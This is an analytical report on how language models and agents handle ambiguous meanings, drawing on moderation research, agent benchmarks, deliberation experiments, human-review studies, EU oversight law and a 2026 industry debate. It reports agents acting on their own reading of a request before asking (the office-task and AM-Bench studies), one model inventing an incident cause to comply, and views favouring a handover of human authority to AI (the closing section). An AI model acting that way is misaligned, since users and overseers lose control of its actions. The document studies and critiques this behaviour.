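Voting, assistance games and calculations under moral uncertainty all need someone to supply the possible readings first as rankings, goals or scores. A language model can start from ordinary sentences and explain what a metaphor might mean, compare two definitions of "need" or ask a user which one applies. The computer reports that Daft and Lengel had in mind in 1986 could do none of this, so the contrast between machines that process data and people who interpret it needs testing again.

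### What a 73% score measures

Li imagines a social media post shared two million times in four hours during a disputed election, in a country with a recent history of ethnic violence. The post uses an ambiguous metaphor in a regional dialect, and the platform must decide whether it is incitement to violence or legitimate protest. A classifier trained on earlier moderation decisions flags the post with 73% confidence.

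The classifier has learned which kinds of post moderators flagged in the past. If its scores are well calibrated, then of every 100 earlier posts with this score, moderators labelled about 73 as incitement. The score doesn't measure the probability that the post will lead to violence, or the share of the public that would read it as a threat. It may also be poorly calibrated for posts in this dialect if the training data contained few of them.

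A calibrated 73% can also arise in two ways. Perhaps 73 of those 100 posts were obvious threats to anyone who knew the dialect and 27 were obvious jokes, but the classifier could not tell them apart. Or perhaps the moderators were divided on all 100 posts, and each moderator had a 73% chance of choosing "incitement". In the first case, better data would help the classifier tell threats from jokes, and its scores would move towards 0% or 100%. If the moderators are divided, better data would only make the 73% more precise.

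Tech Policy Press' *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* describes research on moderation in a region of Ethiopia where war broke out in 2020. The study used a post-labelling exercise and interviews with 15 former moderators, and found both missing knowledge and disagreement. Moderators needed to know local dialects, because the same word can mean different things in different places. But cultural context could also lead people to disagree about how to categorise a post.

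In Li's case, a dialect speaker might explain that "clear the weeds" normally means voting officials out, but that a militia used the phrase before a massacre. Everyone might then agree that the writer meant the election and that some readers will take the phrase as a call to attack. The post is then protest if incitement depends on the writer's intention, but incitement if it depends on the likely effect. The score gives no basis for choosing between those definitions, although past moderators may have favoured one.

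Different AI systems can also apply different definitions to the same sentence. *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent Detecting Hate Speech*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, reports a comparison of moderation systems on 1.3 million generated sentences, including some that used a slur while praising a group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral moderation tool treated the slur as harmful regardless of context, while other systems seemed to judge the sentence by its overall sentiment. Those models are now old, but the comparison shows that a platform could change its working definition of hate speech just by switching suppliers.

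### Ambiguity collapse

Unlike a classifier, a language model can supply a definition that nobody gave it. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) say ambiguity collapse occurs when a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings and bypasses the people who would normally debate the meaning and justify their choice.

One of their examples is an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, which said it could. Other prompts produced the opposite answer. Each answer came with a tidy explanation, but "landscaping" can mean making land more attractive, looking after its plants or altering it for some other purpose. Newsom discussed the experiment in a separate opinion, and the court decided the case on other grounds.

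People also settle ambiguous terms all the time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose a meaning to be useful. They give three reasons to treat models differently from people. A model is cheap to use and always available, so its preferred meaning can spread through a huge number of decisions. Users tend to take its polished prose as the final answer, whereas they might discuss a colleague's opinion. And when a court or a medical board fixes a meaning, people can usually find out who decided and why, and can challenge the decision.

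These differences depend on how people use the models. A platform could publish the definition of incitement that its model applies and let users appeal. A human moderator who spends ten seconds on each post gives no reasons either. The differences are therefore much larger when a model replaces a court than when it replaces a hurried official.

The paper sorts the risks into three levels:

| Level | What people may lose | Example |
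|---|---|---|
| Process | The chance to think a question through, learn from doing so, or help decide what a term means | A museum chatbot tells visitors what a painting means |
| Output | Sight of other meanings, borderline cases and the values behind an answer | A hiring manager asks who is "most qualified" and receives a name |
| Ecosystem | Variety in how a society uses a term, and shared words that different groups can interpret in their own way | Researchers reuse a model's labels for "toxic" posts as if they were facts |

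The model has weighed productivity, leadership and teamwork against one another. The hiring manager might have weighed them differently, but may mistake the model's answer for a measurement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "normative smuggling", because the answer contains a value judgement that looks like a finding.

One ecosystem risk is that AI assistants could break up agreements that depend on vague wording. The donor, government and camp leaders who agreed to "help the most vulnerable" could lose their shared project if an assistant put a precise definition into the first draft of the plan. But the definition might also help them by exposing their disagreement before the warehouse runs short. Whether it is better to expose the disagreement or leave the wording vague depends on whether they still have time to talk.

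*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* is a conceptual paper, and its examples show that these risks are plausible but do not measure how common they are. The paper also makes its concept hard to test by comparing models. Some developers train a model to criticise its own answers using written principles, such as choosing what is best for humanity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a study in which several models applied such principles and disagreed about "humanity's benefit" in 85% of scenarios. They take this as a sign that the principle leaves a moral choice to the model, but add that agreement might be even more worrying because it would hide the choice. If both results support the concern, neither can establish whether a term is contested, and researchers would have to ask informed people whether they disagree about it.

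Gur-Arieh and colleagues trace the problem to four causes and suggest remedies for each:

- Training rewards confident answers. Developers could also reward a model for listing the possible meanings, asking a question or declining to choose.
- Many organisations ask a model for a single label. They could let it send borderline cases to people.
- Chat windows encourage one question and one answer. They could show several interpretations side by side, with a way to switch between "best guess" and "alternatives".
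- Requests leave things out. Someone who asks for a picture of "a woman in a kitchen" has not specified her age, race or clothes, so the software could offer controls for these.

One proposed moderation system checks each post against several paraphrases of the same policy and, if the verdicts differ, sends the post to the people who write the policy. This would catch cases where small changes in wording change the verdict, but not cases where the model judges "incitement" by the poster's intention under every paraphrase, even if half the country thinks the likely effect matters more.

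### How often models leave a question open

In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to count how often models treat an open question as settled. They wrote 24 short prompts about unclear social situations, such as a supervisor who has been cold in two meetings without saying why. Half the prompts were in the first person, and half described somebody else. In March 2025 they gave each prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash, with an instruction that described the situation as ambiguous. The first author coded the 72 answers.

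An answer counted as keeping the ambiguity open only if it acknowledged that the matter was unresolved, did not settle on one interpretation and gave no advice that assumed one. By the paper's count, nine answers (12.5%) met this standard. One that did not was Gemini's answer about a date who had laughed all evening but left without mentioning another meeting. It described "a strong possibility" that she was interested.

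The paper's figures for each model do not fit the total of nine. All 24 Gemini answers, 23 of GPT's and 16 of Claude's gave unwarranted advice that assumed an interpretation, which leaves nine that did not. But 22 of Claude's answers used cautious words while still favouring one conclusion, so at most one GPT answer and two Claude answers had neither fault. The number that kept the question fully open was therefore probably three or fewer.

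The models developed the narrator's own interpretation in 13 of 36 answers to first-person prompts and 7 of 36 answers to third-person prompts. They replaced it with an equally confident alternative in 3 first-person and 6 third-person answers, so they were not simply flattering their users. For instance, when a student suspected that a teacher had a low opinion of them, Claude said the student was "probably reading too much into it".

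The standard was strict and may have penalised some sensible advice. Gemini suggested "a direct, but gentle, conversation" with a friend who had not repaid a debt. Yuan and colleagues counted this as closure because it treated the debt as an awkward oversight, but talking to the friend is also a way to find out whether it was an oversight.

Most of the prompts also concern a missing fact. The supervisor probably knows the reason for the coldness, even if the employee does not. The study is therefore better evidence that the models of early 2025 were overconfident about other people's motives than that they mishandled disputes over meaning. It used one coder and one answer per model to each prompt, so it gives only a rough idea of how often this happened.

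### Finding ambiguities on request

Models do much better when told to look for ambiguity. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, wrote 30 business scenarios, each with three ambiguities drawn from four types: missing context, undefined terms, contradictory information and unclear language. One scenario concerned an AI companion called Kai. The company's constitution banned features that create psychological dependency, an investor wanted users to return as much as possible every day, and the launch had to achieve "broad market adoption".

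Four models received definitions and examples of the four types and an instruction to find exactly three. They identified between 83% and 96% of the types correctly, but random guessing would get 75% right on average, because each scenario contained three of the four types. A better measure is how often a model found all three, which can be calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Types correctly identified, out of 90 | Scenarios with all three correct, out of 30 |
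|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 (96%) | **26** |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 83 (92%) | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79 (88%) | 19 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 Chat | 75 (83%) | 15 |
| Random guessing | 67.5 (75%) | 7.5 |

All four models did better than chance, and Gemini did much better. They were good at spotting undefined terms and contradictions, which are the types closest to equivocality. They had more trouble with unclear sentences. For example, "all new and underperforming channels" could mean channels that are both new and underperforming, or all channels in either group. The test doesn't show whether the models would have noticed these problems without the definitions and the instruction.

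Three management academics then answered Gemini's clarifying questions. In the Kai scenario, their answers put users' long-term health above the investor's demand. Gemini wrote recommendations for the original scenarios, for versions with one ambiguity left, and for fully clarified versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the recommendations from 1 to 5. The average score for keeping to the task's constraints rose from 3.15 with three ambiguities to 4.53 with none. Practicality scores did not change significantly, so a manager could receive a plan that looked just as workable even if nobody had settled what the goal meant.

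Gemini recommended limits and warnings for Kai both before and after the clarification. Its first answer resolved the conflict itself, on the grounds that the company's constitution "must override" the investor's demand. A manager could have objected because the answer included that reason. If it had recommended the limits without mentioning the conflict, the manager might not have known there was anything to object to.

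The study also tested whether models would go along with flawed instructions, which AI researchers call sycophancy. One instruction defined broad adoption of a cure for global loneliness as 100 users in the first month. Claude challenged this definition, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted it. Another instruction was to convert half of a firm's bottle customers to tubes without losing any bottle sales. Gemini and Claude challenged it, GPT identified the problem but tried to comply, and DeepSeek accepted it. Only DeepSeek went along with an instruction to invent the cause of an incident. The study used one scenario for each kind of flaw, which is too little evidence to rank the models. However, the results show that a model can be good at finding undefined terms and still accept an absurd definition from the person in charge.

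### Agents that guess

An agent that picks the wrong meaning may send an email or delete a file, whereas a chatbot would produce a bad paragraph. Several tests published in late 2026 measure whether agents ask what the user means before acting.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models office tasks, 45 of which were ambiguous. In one, the user asks for Alice's "Q3 Plan" email to be forwarded, but Alice has sent two with that subject. Every model had instructions to ask a short question instead of guessing, but the models changed something before asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs, ranging from 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62% for DeepSeek V3.2. The rate was 11% when the items were largely isolated and 76% when they belonged to an email thread, a recurring event or a similar structure. The models held back in most ambiguous runs, so they often recognised the problem, but less reliably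 when records were linked.

An agent can also guess correctly, which makes its understanding look better than it is. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gives agents images from a user's point of view and has them select items on a website. The researchers reviewed 78 successful runs by four models on tasks that called for clarification. In 69 of them, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose, and in just three runs the agent had received an answer that settled the matter.

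In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks to separate different kinds of gap in the instructions. In each version, the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), for a total of 20,160 runs. An agent succeeded if it finished the intended task and obeyed all the intended restrictions.

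| Information given to the agent | Finished the task | Obeyed the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | **98.7%** | **76.5%** |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous restrictions | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing restrictions | **77.5%** | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The bottom row is partly unfair to the agents, since no one can reliably follow a rule they haven't been told about. But it shows why a missing restriction is harder to notice than a missing goal. An agent tends to get stuck without a goal, but it can finish the job without the restrictions and give the user no sign that anything is wrong.

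Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They assumed that an agent that asked would then do as well as it did with full information. On that assumption, the success rate with a missing goal would rise from 12.5% to 36.6%, but the rate with missing restrictions would reach only 3.2%, because agents rarely asked about them. How often agents asked also depended on the harness, the software that developers build around the model. Across the incomplete versions, the same five models asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

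Newer models do not ask much more often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents with simulated users who left out some of their requirements. On information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions agents asked across all models and tasks, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said. The simulated users' answers conflicted with the task 9% of the time.

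Telling a model to ask more is not enough, according to Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. In their experiments, prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Their alternative is to train a model with two rewards. One depends on whether it asks when a request is ambiguous and answers when it is clear. The other measures how much the user's reply helps:

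log P(a | q, r) − log P(a | q),

where q is the request, r is the reply, a is the correct answer and P is the probability that a separate, fixed model gives to that answer. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the question earns log 4. If the reply changes nothing, the question earns zero.

This reward requires a correct answer, which the user's hidden intention provides. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) likewise treats a good question as one that reduces uncertainty about the user's true goal. The agent tests also assume a right answer, because the user knows what the request about Alice's email means. These tests show that agents often choose a meaning without telling anyone, but in each case the agent could resolve the ambiguity by asking the user one question.

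Asking the user is not enough to settle a dispute about meaning. If an agent asks the medical coordinator what "need" means, the coordinator can reply "capacity to benefit". The agent then has no uncertainty left about what its user means, but it has not asked the nurse from Camp C, who disagrees. An agent could score perfectly on all of these tests and still help one side act as though the dispute were settled.

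### Drafting common ground

The best evidence that a language model can help several people agree comes from experiments with the "Habermas Machine". Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published the results in 2024. They named the system after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that public decisions gain legitimacy from free and reasoned discussion. It works as follows:

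1. A small group of people each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the winner.
4. The participants criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised one.

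More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the research. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and independent judges rated the system's statements as clearer and fairer. The groups were also less divided after the process. The revised statements reflected the minority's criticisms as well as the majority's view.

This result is evidence that AI can help when interpretations conflict. The participants had different opinions and values, and the system found wording that more of them could support. But people still supplied the opinions, criticised the draft and decided whether to endorse it. The result is therefore compatible with Li's view that only the people involved can settle such a disagreement, provided that view allows a machine to write the text they agree on.

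The experiment was also easier than a real negotiation in some ways. The human mediators were not professionals, and the participants had no history with one another and nothing to gain or lose when their group endorsed a statement. A group may also endorse a statement because each member reads it differently, like the signatories who agreed to "help the most vulnerable". In a harder test, participants would each use their agreed statement to divide 600 treatments without consulting one another, and researchers would check whether their answers matched.

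Public bodies have since used AI to look for agreement on a larger scale. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted ideas for the area's future and voted on one another's, and AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit summarised the results. An exercise like this can show officials which proposals have wide support, but they still have to decide what to do about the others.

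Long-standing groups pose a different difficulty, because their written words may carry only part of the meaning. *How Much Can AI Understand?* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2026) draws on two studies of how experienced Wikipedia editors follow long arguments. The editors paid attention to the arguments and the topic, but also to the community's norms, how people had applied those norms before, who was speaking and that person's history. Similarly, a newcomer to a company might need a senior colleague to explain that one objection matters more than the others because the group usually defers to the person who raised it.

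If the software leaves a minority's objection out of a summary because the objection looks unimportant, the group may act on an agreement it never reached, and the dispute may return later. Cho and colleagues therefore want AI to find, rank, connect and present the relevant material, with links to the original discussion, and leave the final interpretation to people. They accept that ranking the material already shapes that interpretation. Their position paper does not test whether groups that follow this advice make better decisions.

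### Chatbots at work

Perozzo, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-mediated Sensemaking*, used Weick's idea of enactment to study how staff at an IT consultancy worked with chatbots. Through repeated exchanges, the chatbots helped staff turn unclear cues into something they could act on, and introduced new ways of understanding a task. What staff expected of a chatbot affected how they used it. The chatbots added equivocality as well as reducing it. This fits Weick's account better than it fits the idea of a machine that only fills in missing facts, because a consultant who gets a second plausible interpretation of a client's request has more to think about. The field study covers one company and describes how staff worked, so it does not establish whether their interpretations were any better.

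Suggestions from AI can also narrow people's thinking. Di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) studied people whose usual way of understanding a situation had failed. When an AI gave them a suggestion without an explanation, they anchored their reasoning on it and ignored other available cues. A further study found signs that this could harm performance. A manager who sees one suggested meaning of "need" may therefore adopt it, even though the software left the choice open. Showing several meanings might reduce the effect, although their order could still influence the choice.

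### Proposing a reading and imposing one

In Li's moderation case, a language model could tell moderators that "clear the weeds" might refer to the election or to an attack, and that the platform's policy does not specify whether intention or effect matters. Current models can do this, at least when someone asks them to. How useful the suggested readings are depends on which ones the model leaves out. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research in which models offered only a few generic accounts of "democracy" and "free speech", and rarer but reasonable ones effectively disappeared.

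To help people agree on a reading, a model would have to do more than list the possible ones. It could collect the views of moderators, local journalists and the rival parties, draft a rule for metaphors during elections, and revise it in response to their objections. The Habermas Machine experiments suggest this might work, although people fighting over an election have much more at stake than the participants did. The rule would count as agreed only if those people accepted it.

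A model's reading can take effect without such agreement. If the platform lets the model's output trigger deletion, the post is removed as incitement, even if the parties still disagree about what it meant. The power to delete comes from the platform's settings, not from skill at interpretation, so even the simple classifier could have it. Two platforms could run the same classifier and get the same 73%, but one would move the post up a moderator's queue, while the other would delete it before anyone who spoke the dialect had read it.

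## Dividing a decision between people and AI

A platform that lets its classifier delete posts also lets it make the final decision on what counts as "incitement", whether or not anyone intended that. An aid agency similarly has to choose whether people review a plan after software has made it or decide what the plan is for before the software starts.

### Reviewing a plan or leading it

Li uses "human-in-the-loop" for arrangements where a person reviews the AI's finished recommendation. Under the alternative, "human-in-the-lead", a person makes the decision and the AI supplies data analysis, scenarios and drafts. Li accepts review for well-defined tasks with occasional odd cases, but gives two arguments against it for contested tasks.

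Reviewers tend to accept what a machine recommends even when it is wrong, a habit known as automation bias. Even a careful reviewer has to work out what "need" means to tell whether a 60/30/10 split between the camps is right, but the software presents that judgement as already made. The reviewer must then reject the software's whole interpretation of the case, often with less information than the software had and under pressure to avoid delays.

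Li recommends human-in-the-lead for any task that scores high on at least three of five features: irreversible consequences, dependence on relationships, contested norms, opponents who adapt, and the need for a named person to answer for the result. Li rates the refugee camps high on irreversibility, norms and accountability. But a bank's task of complying with a law that requires fairness without defining it scores high on only two, and Li still places it among the tasks that people should lead. A simpler test would be whether the people involved disagree about what a need or a goal means, as they do in both cases.

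### A procedure for the three camps

An optimiser cannot start without a reading, data cannot choose one, and an AI agent may pick one without telling anybody. An agency can allow for all of this by dividing the work as follows:

1. Ask whether a perfect dataset would end the disagreement.
2. Separate the factual estimates from the choices of meaning.
3. Have the AI compute the best plan under each reading, with no default.
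4. Have an accountable body choose a reading and record its reasons.
5. Let the AI optimise within that choice.
6. Reopen the choice when agreed signs appear, and give affected people an appeal.

In the invented example, the agency has 600 treatments for 1,200 patients, of whom 600 are in Camp A, 300 in Camp B and 300 in Camp C. Each treatment averts 0.10 deaths in Camp A, 0.08 in Camp B and 0.05 in Camp C.

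Nobody has a perfect dataset, so the agency can give the medical coordinator, the nurse from Camp C and the camp leaders the same hypothetical figures, including the results of every plan, and ask each of them privately which plan they would choose. If they agree, they were arguing about facts, and the agency should send out surveyors. If they still disagree, a better survey will not settle the matter. Some may disagree only because they want more medicine for their own camp, so the agency could also hide the camps' names and see who changes their answer.

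The agency then sorts the open questions.

| Question | Would complete data answer it? | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| How many patients does Camp A have? | Yes | Surveyors, with software that looks for copied forms |
| How many deaths would earlier treatment avert in Camp C? | Yes | Doctors, with a forecasting model |
| Will the guards admit a mobile team? | Partly, since they may change their minds | Staff who know the guards |
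| Does need mean danger or capacity to benefit? | No | The accountable body |
| Must every camp receive something? | No | The accountable body |

This division fits older research on automation. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, cite evidence that automation causes fewer problems when it collects information, analyses it and carries out the decision than when it makes the decision.

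Even the factual work needs some human checking. Vinck and Pham (2026) report in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* that language models analyse interviews reasonably well when people directly state a need such as food or shelter, but less well when fear, stigma or culture affects how people describe discrimination or threats to their safety. A model could therefore count Camp C's hungry families correctly but miss what they say about the guards.

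The optimiser has already produced a plan for each of the three readings, and these plans avert 60, 49.5 and 45 deaths. It can also calculate how many fewer deaths a compromise would avert. Each plan below guarantees treatment to a minimum share of patients in every camp, then averts as many deaths as possible.

| Minimum share treated in each camp | Split (A/B/C) | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
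| 0% | 600/0/0 | **60** |
| 10% | 540/30/30 | 57.9 |
| 25% | 450/75/75 | 54.75 |
| 50% | 300/150/150 | 49.5 |

Each extra percentage point means 0.21 fewer deaths averted. The software should list the plans in random order and not mark any as recommended. The parties should also be able to add readings before they see the results, since whoever writes the list can leave out one that somebody cares about.

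Suppose a committee with members from all three camps, chaired by the agency's director, chooses the 25% minimum. The committee records that it chose this minimum because every community should see some benefit from the clinics. It also records that the choice is expected to result in 5.25 additional deaths and that the nurse from Camp C wanted a higher minimum.

Computer logs would be a poor substitute for that record. Tallam (2026), in *The Khipu Problem*, compares them to khipus, the knotted cords on which the Inca kept records. Many khipus survive, but scholars can read them only in part. Similarly, an organisation may keep every prompt and approval and still be unable to work out who authorised an action. Tallam proposes recording which evidence people used, which they had but did not use, and which they could not obtain. For the committee, the evidence it could not obtain might include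 death records from Camp C.

The AI can now manage deliveries and update the split when the facts change, without another meeting, as long as the reading stays the same. For example, if a mobile team raises the deaths averted per treatment in Camp C from 0.05 to 0.12, the same rule gives a split of 225/75/300 and averts 64.5 deaths.

Other changes should return the decision to the committee. For example, the committee might decide that the guaranteed minimum may lead to no more than six extra deaths. If a better drug raised Camp A's figure to 0.12 and nothing else changed, the minimum would lead to 8.25 extra deaths, and the software would have to return the choice to the committee. People need to watch for some signs, such as new violence against the minority in Camp C.

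Patients also need a way to appeal. A patient whose record is wrong can ask a clinic to correct it, but one who thinks the rule itself is unjust has to be able to complain to the committee. Vinck and Pham argue that no AI system should determine access to aid unless people have a meaningful appeal and a human decision-maker has clear authority to reverse the result. The agency cannot recall medicine it has sent, so it should hold back a few treatments for successful appeals.

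### Do reviewers correct bad recommendations?

Li's argument about automation bias can be tested by experiment, and the results are less uniform than Li suggests. In one of Li's own examples, oncologists at some hospitals showed the opposite tendency, rejecting up to half of the treatments that IBM's Watson recommended.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result. When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant never responds, a Californian court has to check the paperwork before it rules for the company. The researchers built an assistant that checks whether the files meet each legal requirement and cites the relevant passages. They trained 66 law students to review these files and gave about half of them the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes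 per case.

Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often (a relative gain of 6.0%) and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The table shows accuracy on four of the seven requirements.

| Requirement | Student alone | AI alone | Student with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | **88%** |
| Balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | **95%** |
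| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | **92%** |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | **93%** | 91% |

The students caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted a few on points that unaided students got right. They did slightly better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant. The citations probably helped, because checking a quoted date was faster than searching 55 pages for it.

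Other studies found that people checked AI output less well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people anchored on a model's score. Their decisions became no more accurate, and the racial gap in those decisions widened in some conditions.

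Judges also vary in how they use algorithmic recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, with no significant change in their error rates. In other studies, judges often overrode the recommendations. One of these studies found that some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they used information it lacked.

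Reviewers can therefore correct an AI, at least when they have time and can see the evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that reviewers should know they may override the system, train on cases with known errors, and face no career penalty for slowing things down. However, few of these findings come from ordinary workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises most research on oversight for either using artificial checking tasks or being purely conceptual.

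These experiments also need a correct answer to count errors. The court study had detailed guidelines, and its annotators marked only 11 of 8,400 items "unclear". Meanwhile, several judges at the same court were considering a stricter interpretation of the rules on hearsay. A student could check the assistant's citations perfectly without learning which interpretation the court should adopt. The evidence therefore weakens Li's claim that review fails in general, but it has little bearing on the argument about contested meanings.

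### Guessing what an AI would choose

Letting an AI choose how to interpret a need or goal would be less risky if people knew which interpretation it would pick. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested how well people predict an AI's choices. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine decisions involving small sums of money. They then predicted the average choice that GPT-4o made on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the actual average.

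| Decision | People's own average | Their prediction for the AI | The AI's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | **49** |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | **12** |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | **10%** |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose themselves than to what the AI chose. Generous people expected a more generous AI than selfish people did. People with more experience of AI predicted no better.

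GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers made it answer without reasoning first, so the gaps may be smaller today. He and colleagues expect the link with people's own preferences to last longer. If a nurse and an accountant have different ideas of need and each assumes that the same AI shares theirs, at least one of them is wrong, however good the model is.

The mistake can make a better AI more harmful. In a simplified version of their model, a person can take a standard action, with an average loss of 1, or delegate to an AI whose choices are off by *b*, with a loss of *b*². The person notices only a fraction *r* of the bias so, if studying the case isn't worthwhile, delegates when (*rb*)² is less than 1. Suppose *r* is 0.2, about the highest value in the experiment. If *b* is 6, the person perceives a bias of 1.2, doesn't delegate and loses 1. If a new AI reduces *b* to 4, the person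 perceives a bias of 0.8, delegates and loses 16.

An agency can reduce the guesswork by having the AI state its reading and show the resulting split before anyone delegates the decision.

### Letting affected people set the weights

The committee in the example speaks for the people its decisions affect. A project in Pittsburgh let some of the people affected by an algorithm set its priorities directly. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit that sends surplus food to charities. The participants were donors, volunteer drivers, people from the charities and the nonprofit's employees.

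Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. A program used the answers to build a model of how much weight that person gave to each feature. When a donation arrived, each participant's model ranked the charities, and a Borda count combined the rankings into a recommendation. The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count: 46% for the employees, 24% for the charities, 19% for the volunteers and 11% for the donors.

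In a test on past donations, the algorithm sent more food to poorer areas than the employees had, without increasing the average journey length. Building the models also made participants more aware of how algorithms work and revealed inconsistencies in the employees' earlier decisions.

The project shows that people can shape an objective without writing code, but their disagreement returns when they decide what share of the vote each group should have. In a choice between two charities, the employees and donors could outvote the charities and volunteers by 57% to 43%. The refugee camps would have the same problem, because Camp A would have half the votes if they were allocated by patient numbers but a third if each camp had one vote.

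Vinck and Pham add that consultation is not enough if outsiders still decide which model to use and how much risk to accept. By that standard, an agency that let the camps set the weights would also have to let them help choose the software and decide when to switch it off.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including software that assesses eligibility for public benefits or helps officials examine asylum claims. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes two requirements of Article 14. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, and to decide not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

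Those duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

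EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company therefore cannot always avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

The two duties in Article 14 concern an output that already exists. A reviewer could have full power to reverse a 60/30/10 split even if nobody had chosen what "need" means. Human-in-the-lead would also require someone to make that choice before the system runs. The Act may not apply to an agency working in a camp outside Europe.

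### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies have been arguing over a much larger version of the same question. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November 2026), Mills (2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI.

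As Mills describes the argument, once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if that makes the decisions worse.

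Executives elsewhere object to this. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants people to have agency over the future. His colleague Dean Ball calls the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball thinks people in the industry share it because they consider a handover inevitable, not because they think it would be good.

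Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports for Newsweek that Amodei wants AI to answer to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei compared the issue to autocracy, where faster decisions would not justify the loss of self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

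Amodei distinguishes governing from completing a task. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, quotes him calling handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used. Amodei has a "mixed" view of letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. Such automation could save lives, but he thinks it may need limits, especially where AI builds the next AI. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products.

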